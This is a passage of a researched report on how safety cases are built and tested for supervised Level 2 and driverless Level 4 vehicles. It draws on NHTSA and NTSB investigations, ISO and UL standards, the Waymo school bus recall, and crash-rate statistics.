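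An assessor also learns little from a track test about drivers who are confused over what the car is doing. Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control, and a firm enough pull on the wheel switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. NHTSA found 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have done this without meaning to or without realising it. With nobody steering, the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane or off the road. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

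These drivers were wrong about whether they or the car was steering, and had only seconds to discover it. They had not missed a hazard on the road. To rule out this confusion, a maker has to show that drivers know which functions are active after they touch the wheel or a pedal.

A driver has to be able to overrule the car at any moment, so she can also do so by mistake. The Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 may be an example, but nobody has established that it was. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was on a residential road with a 30 mph limit. At the junction where the road ended, the car had to turn right, but it went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside.

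The driver told police that he had passed out. Investigators found searches on his phone including "Tesla FSD too timid", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. By 2 July he had been charged with manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). The pedal data alone can't show whether he fainted, mistook the accelerator for the brake, or floored it on purpose. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although The Next Web treats its report as clearing the software.

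If the driver fainted, Tesla's safety case would need to address whether the car should have detected it. If he confused the pedals, Tesla would need to consider whether the car should obey full throttle on a short street with a house at the end. NHTSA's 111 steering cases are much better evidence than the Katy case about accidental override in general.

### Staying where the system is meant to work

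A maker can support the fourth claim by telling drivers where to use the system, or by stopping the system from engaging anywhere else. Instructions are weak evidence because, as Koopman points out, drivers can't judge when worn lane markings have become too faint for a camera, or when haze has thickened into fog.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, where no truck should be crossing, but the car let drivers use it on other roads. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and in that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

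Even a little use outside the design domain can undermine the calculation. Suppose a system errs once every 1,000 miles on the roads it was designed for and once every 50 miles elsewhere. If drivers do 5% of their miles elsewhere, its overall error rate nearly doubles, to about one every 510 miles. To keep the driver and system together as safe as before, the driver would have to roughly halve the share of errors that go uncaught.

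Ford enforced its domain better than Tesla had. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, and the NTSB calls this restriction beneficial. Ford placed fewer limits on the hands-on version, which drivers can engage on most roads with suitable lane markings and at up to 113 miles per hour.

The Philadelphia crash exposed another gap, because conditions had changed on a road that was on Ford's approved list. The crash happened in a work zone with narrowed lanes and a 45 mile-per-hour limit, and the Ford was doing about 72. BlueCruise did not adapt to work zones unless the lanes became too narrow or closed. Drivers could use BlueCruise without Ford's speed-limiting feature, and even with it they could set a speed 20 miles per hour over the limit. A list of approved roads is therefore not enough to show that a system stays within its domain.

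### How the standards treat the driver

*ISO 26262* deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether those involved could avoid it (*controllability*). A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and difficult to control if fewer than 90% could.

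The rating affects how rigorously the maker has to engineer the part. A steering fault that could kill someone and could occur in everyday driving gets the strictest grade, D, if drivers could hardly control it. If the maker shows that the fault is "simply controllable", the grade falls to B. This gives the maker an incentive to judge faults easier to control, and the standard allows it to assume a driver who is fit to drive, licensed and taking due care. Even at the 99% threshold, one driver in 100 could fail to control the fault, the same proportion as for the bored driver in the worked example.

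*ISO 21448* covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken. For example, the cruise control on the Ford in San Antonio ignored a stationary car, as Ford had designed it to. The standard also requires makers to consider *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the maker didn't intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Makers must therefore analyse and reduce the risk that a driver will come to trust the car and pick up a phone. The standard doesn't cover deliberate tampering with the system.

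A maker that relies on both standards should check that its assumptions about the driver are consistent across them. It can't assume an alert driver when rating controllability and then predict a distracted one when analysing misuse.

*UN Regulation 171*, in force since September 2024, is a legal requirement for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a disengaged driver with increasing urgency, and respond safely if the driver doesn't react. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and confusion about which functions are active, and must not market the system as more capable than it is.

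The United States has no equivalent. The NTSB found no comprehensive federal guidelines for Level 2 design, and the Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5. An American carmaker can set its own limits on how long a driver may look away.

### How well the safeguards work

Camera monitoring is clearly better than steering sensors because it measures where the driver is looking. Its value depends on the thresholds, as the two Ford crashes showed, and many makers have set weak ones. In its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards, published in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

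Escalating alerts start with a light or a message, then add sound and vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down, and Ford's system brakes to about 6 miles per hour or to a stop. In an IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, and NTSB reports that they got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. They usually touched the wheel within a few seconds, and the alerts escalated less often after the first week. But as they learned the pattern, they also took their hands off again sooner after each alert, so the drop in escalations doesn't show that they had learned to pay attention.

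Lockouts are meant to deter drivers from ignoring alerts. NHTSA described an early version in 2017, when it closed its first Autopilot investigation without identifying a defect trend. A driver who ignored the warnings could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. This lockout penalizes only drivers who don't respond, so it would not have stopped the San Antonio driver, who looked up after each alert and then looked away again. A lockout based on the number of alerts or the total time spent looking away might have stopped him.

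Cooperative steering lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation, who watched videos of highway situations and said what they would do. The Ford and Nissan systems are cooperative, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stop steering when the driver steers. Owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when a trailer was weaving in and out of its lane, and 40% less likely when the trailer was steady but close to the line.

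The survey recorded what people said they would do, and Ford owners may differ from Tesla owners in other ways. But the two groups' answers did not show this difference when the road was clear, which makes it less likely that one group was simply more cautious. A cooperative design should also prevent some of the accidental overrides that NHTSA found in Autopilot, because nudging the wheel would not turn off the steering assistance. It did not help the two Ford drivers, neither of whom was steering.

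Automatic emergency braking can act as a backstop when the driver and the Level 2 system both fail. In both Ford crashes it was switched on but did not brake. Ford told NTSB it did not expect current camera-and-radar systems to respond reliably to a stationary car at highway speed at night. A new federal standard requires braking for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles per hour, in daylight and darkness. It was due to apply to nearly all new vehicles by September 2029, but Mueller notes in *Advanced driver assistance* that NHTSA now wants to extend the deadline to 2031.

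Most of this evidence is about driver behaviour, so a maker can't assume that fewer long glances mean proportionally fewer crashes. Mueller reports that IIHS found no crash reduction from partial automation beyond what the crash-avoidance features sold with it provide.

### The US investigations in late 2026

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from relying too much on the automation. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably from a phone. It also listed shortcomings in the Ford's automation as contributing causes in both cases. In San Antonio the system failed to detect the stationary car, and in Philadelphia speed limiting was poorly integrated with BlueCruise.

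NTSB recommended that Ford count repeated short glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter speed tolerances. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in every new Level 2 car. NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* listed all six new ones as open on 21 April 2026.

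NTSB also identified a weakness in how makers learn of their own cars' crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called. Its cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, and the company filed 2,439, or about 85%, of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025. NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported. A maker that doesn't hear about its crashes can't use a low count as evidence for its safety case.

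NHTSA can seek recalls, and its Autopilot investigation led Tesla to recall more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their controls on driver attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Compared with other makers' systems, Autopilot monitored drivers weakly and set unusually few limits on where and how they could use it.

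The Washington Times (2024) reported that drivers could opt out of many of the safeguards added by the recall. After cars with the remedy crashed, NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the remedy worked. Quartz reported that the agency's preliminary tests had also raised concerns.

Two further NHTSA investigations concern FSD. NHTSA opened the first in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. The investigation covers 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), and NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July. It asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

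The second began in October 2025 and covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. NHTSA found that these violations seemed most frequent at intersections, where the driver may have only a second or two to realise that the car isn't going to stop for a red light.

NHTSA has closed a separate investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists. Drivers can handle this error more easily than most other errors, because sudden braking gets their attention and they can press the accelerator. A driver who isn't watching gets no such warning when the car fails to brake.

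## Making the safety case for a driverless Level 4 system

A Level 4 car has no driver to make up for its errors, so its maker has to claim that the system alone is acceptably safe throughout its design domain. The system here includes the remote staff, maintenance crews and software updates that keep the car running. Five claims have to hold:

1. The car perceives the road and decides what to do well enough.
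2. It detects its own faults and the edge of its domain.
3. When it can't go on, it reaches a minimal risk condition safely.
4. Remote assistance and fleet operations don't add danger.
5. Monitoring after launch finds what earlier testing missed.

### Why the car has to catch its own errors

Suppose a robotaxi meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. It recognises 99 of every 100 such situations and stops safely in 99 of every 100 that it recognises. It therefore misses one such situation every million miles and stops unsafely about as often, which adds up to one failure about every 500,000 miles.

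Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 40 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. A fleet driving that much with these invented failure rates would have four unhandled problems a week.

A Level 4 car has no supervisor who could get bored as the software improves. But the share of problems that the car recognises may still fall, because engineers tend to fix common problems first and the ones that remain are more unusual. The sensors and software that misread a scene may also be the only things on board that could detect the mistake.

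### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

Two documents describe what a Level 4 safety case should contain. The first, UL 4600, is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) dates the first edition to 2020 and the third to March 2023. The standard lists many topics, called prompt elements, and the maker must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each of them. It does not prescribe a design or a pass mark.

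A maker can exclude a difficult condition from the car's domain, but it must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that isn't meant to drive in snow. Unforecast snow can still fall mid-trip, so the maker has to show that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane. It also needs evidence that such snow is rare enough in the city where the car operates for the occasional in-lane stop to be an acceptable risk.

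Under a draft of UL 4600, a claim about perception needs at least two figures: how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, 2021). UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the safety argument remains true after launch. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that the maker must act when an indicator shows a violation.

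UL 4600 doesn't settle how much risk society should accept. It also doesn't cover whether a remote human can drive the car safely, so a company that uses remote driving needs a separate argument for it. An independent assessor must check the company's safety case, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may work for that company. The company doesn't have to publish the case.

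ISO/TS 5083 covers Level 3 and 4 systems from design through testing to operation on the road. The contents listed in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) include setting criteria for acceptable risk, designing and testing the system, monitoring it in the field, managing changes and dealing with crashes. They also include examples of what the maker has to arrange outside the car, such as instructions for emergency crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service.

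The document is a technical specification, a step below a full international standard. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it came out in April 2025, and this exemption covers much of what is on the road in 2026. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025.

### How Waymo structures its case

Waymo has published more about its method than about its results. The top claim in its safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives. Operational hazards come from running the service, including remote assistance, roadside help and maintenance. The case covers the whole ride-hailing service because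 a car that drives well could still be dangerous if, for example, a depot fails to clean its sensors.

Before Waymo approves a software release, it checks the release against twelve criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes these criteria, which correspond roughly to the five claims above, although several bear on more than one claim.

| Claim | Waymo's criteria |
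|---|---|
| Perceives and decides well enough | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision rate; compliance with road rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations that could cause severe injury |
| Detects faults and the edge of its domain | System safety analysis; verification of requirements |
| Stops safely | Improper stops, strandings and slowing |
| Remote assistance and operations add no danger | Cybersecurity; the operational part of the system safety analysis |
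| Monitoring finds what testing missed | Field monitoring; tracking of unresolved risks; worst-plausible-case assessment of bugs |

The person responsible for each method reports on the release to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve the release with limits on where the cars go, how many miles they drive and how quickly the new software spreads through the fleet. A car may be ready for light rain in one city before it is ready for heavy rain in another.

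Waymo doesn't add the twelve results into a single score, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one reliable number. But this leaves the final decision to judgement, and the paper omits the numerical targets an outsider would need to check it. Separate teams write the safety case and run the tests, but both work for Waymo. An outside assessor can therefore judge from the published papers whether Waymo asks sensible questions, but not whether it answered them well for a particular release.

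### Perceiving and deciding

To test collision avoidance, Waymo puts its software into situations where another road user causes the danger, such as a car pulling out of a side street. It compares the results with those of a modeled driver who is sober and always watching the road. For each group of situations, it scores the software as better than, worse than or the same as the modeled driver, based on whether collisions happened and how badly they would have injured someone.

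Waymo also predicts how often a new release will crash per million miles. It combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of what the car would have done in events from earlier driving. The prediction is only as accurate as the simulation, and it can't include dangers that neither the cars nor the engineers have come across.

This claim therefore typically fails in rare situations. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. It tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine crossing on red with its siren on. Others drove into wet concrete or dragged downed power lines along a street.

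Engineers can fix each of these once they know about it, but they also need to estimate how many they haven't found. Waymo tracks how quickly it discovers new kinds of situation that could cause severe injury. If a million miles of driving reveals ten new kinds and the next million reveals nine, the list of known kinds is probably far from complete. If the next million reveals none, there is stronger evidence that the list is nearly complete for those streets, though the company would have to start counting again in a city with different conditions, such as trams.

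### Detecting faults and the edge of the domain

Under ISO 26262, a Level 2 maker can justify less rigorous engineering for a steering fault by showing that nearly all drivers could control it. A driverless car has nobody to control the fault, and Koopman and Widen call this part of the standard potentially problematic for such cars. A Level 4 maker has to rely on backup hardware and on software that detects the fault. It can test both by disconnecting a sensor or corrupting its data and recording how long the car takes to respond.

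The edge of the domain is harder to test because it can depend on changing conditions as well as location. A company can keep its cars off unpaved roads by leaving those roads out of the map, but a paved road can lose its lane markings overnight when a crew resurfaces it. Under UL's guidance, the safety case should explain how the company will find out about such changes quickly. The car also needs a safe response when conditions put it outside its domain without warning, since refusing a trip can't always prevent this.

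### Stopping in a bad place

A car that stops when it can't handle a situation usually lowers its own risk of a crash, but it can raise the risk to other people. When Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents injured someone. They still delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency, and a crash count would omit almost all of them.

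A car can stop successfully and still create a hazard, for example by blocking a fire station, so measuring only how often cars manage to stop would miss some of the risk. Waymo's criterion for stops sets target rates for stopping near fast roads, delaying other vehicles and getting stranded, and estimates how much these events add to the collision rate.

Stops are more dangerous when many cars make them at once. Koopman and Widen cite a mass stranding that a robotaxi company blamed on a concert overloading the mobile phone network, even though the cars were on a different street. They asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or knocked out traffic lights. Part of that scenario occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout darkened traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said a spike in the cars' requests to remote staff for confirmation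 had slowed the replies.

Staffing for an ordinary day doesn't cover such an event. If there are 70 agents for 3,000 cars and only one car in ten requests help at the same time, the agents receive 300 requests at once. A safety case that treats each car's need for help as independent of the others would badly underestimate the wait.

### Moving after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

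Cruise said in its recall report the following month that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled out of traffic, a standard safety manoeuvre that is often the right response to a side impact. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software would keep a car stationary after a collision of this kind.

Cruise portrayed the crash as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reply that the robotaxi could arguably have driven more defensively and perhaps avoided hitting the pedestrian. They also argue that after hitting someone, a car shouldn't move until it has established where that person is. A maker could write that rule without foreseeing that another car would hit her first, because it only needs to consider that its own car will one day hit a pedestrian.

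The crash also damaged trust in the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and investigators later found that Cruise's early accounts to regulators left out or obscured the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Regulators rely on a company's own recordings to learn how its software behaved, so a safety case also depends on the company reporting its failures honestly.

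The sequence was better after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child reported minor injuries. But the two cases are not a fair comparison of the companies' software, because the child was not trapped under the car.

### Errors that remote staff add

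Remote assistance can catch software errors, but it can also introduce errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

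The software had done the difficult part correctly by stopping and identifying the likely reason to stop. The car then left a safe position because a human gave a wrong answer. A maker could reduce this risk by requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes something that looks like a school bus, or by keeping the car stopped while its sensors still detect a stop arm. Either measure would cause some unnecessary waiting.

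Five human drivers passed the same bus, which makes the car's behaviour look less unusual but doesn't make passing the bus safe for the children. A dangerous car could therefore pass an acceptance test that only requires it to behave no worse than the drivers around it.

### How one software release spread the school bus error

A bad software release affects a whole fleet, unlike one human driver's bad habit, which affects one car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes an error of this kind step by step.

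Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

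Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. At about two million miles a week, the fleet could have covered about 16 million miles between the first incident and the end of the installation. Waymo knew of 12 citations from that period that were related to the error. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

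The report lists no collisions, so a crash rate alone would not have revealed the defect. NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a single reported incident in Atlanta. The agency inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably already happened. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, states that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

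The recall also shows a limit of gradual rollouts. Waymo releases software gradually so that unexpected problems appear while few cars have it, but the first known incident came only after most cars had the new release. Any one car rarely meets a loading school bus, so a small group of cars can drive for weeks without revealing the problem. Testing needs to include these encounters deliberately and repeat them whenever a change elsewhere in the software could affect how the car interprets a bus.

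### The recall query of November 2026

Waymo believed that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Incidents continued, including the one in January and another in Austin on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

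On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

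The fix may have helped even if most incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose the cars passed 15 buses in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 20 in the next 30 school weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.9 to 0.7, even with more incidents after the fix than before. An assessor needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, as well as how often they passed one.

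Waymo's lack of citations is also incomplete evidence. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it and someone issues the ticket. Waymo's cars record their own surroundings, so the company could count every encounter and give regulators a failure rate.

The January incident suggests one reason violations could continue even if the original fix worked. The fix changed how the software weighed holding up a bus against staying still, so it couldn't prevent a remote agent from giving a wrong answer. If NHTSA finds that the violations have several causes, the recall will have removed only one of them.

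NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency opened the petition on 9 October to decide whether the allegation warrants an investigation. The petition involves no reported crashes.

### How safe is safe enough

The verdict on the school bus case depends on the test for acceptable safety. Developers and regulators mostly use three tests: whether the system is better than the average driver, whether it is as good as a careful and competent driver, and whether it is free of unreasonable risk.

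*Better than the average driver* is the easiest standard to check, because police and insurers already count human crashes. The moral argument for it is also strong, because if driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, holding them back until they are nearly perfect means more injuries in the meantime. Safety engineers call this test positive risk balance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 lists it alongside other principles, such as matching comparable existing systems and reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

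The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. If impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober ones, the average crash rate is 1.45 times the sober rate (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10). A robotaxi that only matches the average would crash 45% more often than a sober driver.

An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If human drivers killed eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians over a given distance, and robotaxis killed one occupant and four pedestrians over the same distance on the same streets, robotaxis would halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Koopman and Widen raise this concern about how harm is distributed, pointing out that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They note, though,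 that the district has some of the most emergency calls in the country.

*A careful and competent driver*, the standard used in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, is a stricter comparison that excludes drunk and reckless drivers. Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so an assessor has to model what one would have done. Waymo's model of an always-attentive driver does this for emergencies that other people cause. It is much less useful for situations such as confusing roadworks, where good drivers might reasonably disagree about what to do.

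*No unreasonable risk* can apply to a single behaviour as well as to total risk. NHTSA, for example, looks for a pattern of specific failures and, according to Koopman and Widen, has not historically excused a defect because the vehicle is safer overall. So although Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark through June 2026, that didn't settle whether its cars' behaviour around school buses was an unreasonable risk. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often humans illegally pass school buses and still decided to issue a recall.

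The weakness of this test is that someone has to decide what is unreasonable. ISO 26262 refers to "valid societal moral concepts", which gives engineers no numerical target. UL 4600 lets a company define acceptable risk in its own safety case, so the company could set a low standard and meet it. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

Favarò and colleagues argue that developers need both overall rates and checks on specific behaviour, and the school bus case supports them. Beating the average driver is a sensible minimum because outsiders can verify it. But a company that meets it should still have to fix known dangers, especially when engineers can do so without taking the cars off the road. This also answers much of the moral argument for the average-driver test, because requiring a fix for one behaviour need not delay the cars'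 other benefits.

### Which regulators require a safety case

The European Union has required something close to a safety case since 2022, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer has to document why its system is free of unreasonable risk, pass an audit of how it manages safety, have the system tested and report on its cars in service. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is one death per 200 million miles.

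Britain's Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 proposals led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case to get a vehicle authorised. The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations.

A United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, with a final vote due that June. The draft combines a safety case with physical tests, monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer. Many governments, including those of the EU, Britain and Japan, base their vehicle approvals on UN regulations.

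In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. Federal law defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk, but it doesn't require a company to submit its safety case before launch. Waymo suggested in 2021 that manufacturers should certify that they have a detailed safety case, as Favarò and colleagues recount. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme with independent assessments in January 2025, and the SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require a safety case.

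California has more direct control because companies need its permits to operate. In April 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed making a safety case part of the application for driverless vehicles.

These duties differ in who examines the safety case. A European authority can refuse approval before a car carries any passengers, but an American company that certifies its own safety case may not face outside review until after an incident. A legal duty to have a safety case is therefore much weaker if nobody outside the company has to read it.

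### The two safety cases side by side

| | Supervised Level 2 | Driverless Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car and an ordinary driver are acceptably safe together | The system alone is acceptably safe throughout its design domain |
| Fallback | The driver takes over immediately | The car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |
| Main evidence | How reliably drivers watch, notice and correct errors; limits on where the system engages | Tests of driving and fault handling; predicted collision rates; reviews of remote staff; field monitoring |
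| Typical failure | The driver stops watching and misses a rare error | The whole fleet shares an error, or a car stops or moves when it shouldn't |
| Who must fix it | The driver in the moment; the maker for weak monitoring, confusing controls or predictable misuse | The developer and the fleet operator |

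## Testing whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes

A Level 2 safety case predicts how often the car will crash with the driver and system working together, and crash records can test that prediction. The obvious test is to compare crashes per mile with the system on and off. The comparison is fair only if the roads, weather, drivers and other safety features are alike in both groups. In every published comparison, at least one of these differs, so the size and direction of the resulting error matter as much as the measured difference in crash rates.

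### Counting the miles

Few carmakers publish how far their cars travel with a Level 2 system on, so outside researchers usually compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, whether or not anyone switched it on.

Drivers leave these systems off most of the time, which dilutes any effect on the crash rates of cars that have them. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites a field study in which Volvo drivers had theirs on for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. Suppose a system prevents a fifth of freeway crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for a fifth of their freeway miles. Cars that have it would then have only 4% fewer freeway crashes (0.2 × 0.2). A study would need thousands of crashes to distinguish 4% from chance, so finding no benefit in a smaller study is weak evidence that there is none. Dilution would also hide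 a harmful effect.

A maker can avoid this problem by publishing crash rates with the system on, but those rates are skewed because drivers choose when to use it and tend to do so on easy roads.

### How road choice can make a useless system look safe

Suppose highways have 1 crash per million miles and city streets have 4, and a Level 2 system changes neither rate. Drivers use the system mostly on highways but split their manual driving evenly between highways and city streets.

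| | Highway miles | City miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Manual driving | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 |

The system appears to prevent 48% of crashes even though it prevents none. Even a system that raised the crash rate by half on both kinds of road would appear safer than manual driving, because its overall rate would be 1.95, which is 22% lower.

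Cicchino reports that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 and had 10% of the crashes, so other roads had about three times as many crashes per mile. This gap is not much smaller than the hypothetical fourfold one.

### Goodall's reanalysis of Autopilot

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for miles driven per crash, both with Autopilot on and in manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It did not publish total crashes or total miles, or break the figures down by road type. Over the eleven quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot on than in manual driving with active safety features.

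In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated the missing road mix from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Their drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles but only 30% of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall counted as freeways. A larger study of ordinary American drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall used that ratio to estimate how often each group would have crashed if 28% of its miles had been on freeways.

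In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. If Autopilot's freeway rate is *r*, its overall rate is 0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r*, or about 1.07*r*, so *r* is about 22.3. On the common mix, Autopilot's rate becomes 0.28*r* + 0.72 × 2.01*r*, which is 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual drivers' road mix was already close to the common one. Autopilot's advantage therefore falls from 51% to 22%.

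After adjustment, Autopilot's average advantage over manual driving across all eleven quarters fell from 43% to 10%. In two quarters, Autopilot had a higher adjusted crash rate than manual driving.

The abstract misleadingly describes this as a comparison of Level 3 with Level 2, but the body of the paper classes Autopilot as Level 2 and the active safety features as Level 1. SAE doesn't count most of those features as driving automation, so the study in effect compares Level 2 with manual driving and provides no evidence about Level 3.

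The 10% difference would also have disappeared if roads other than freeways had been 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways, instead of 2.01 times. Goodall couldn't correct for weather, or for drivers switching Autopilot off before lane changes and exits, where crashes are more likely. Tesla's figures from those years are therefore poor evidence that Autopilot prevented crashes, though they don't show that it caused more.

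### The Nissan and BMW studies

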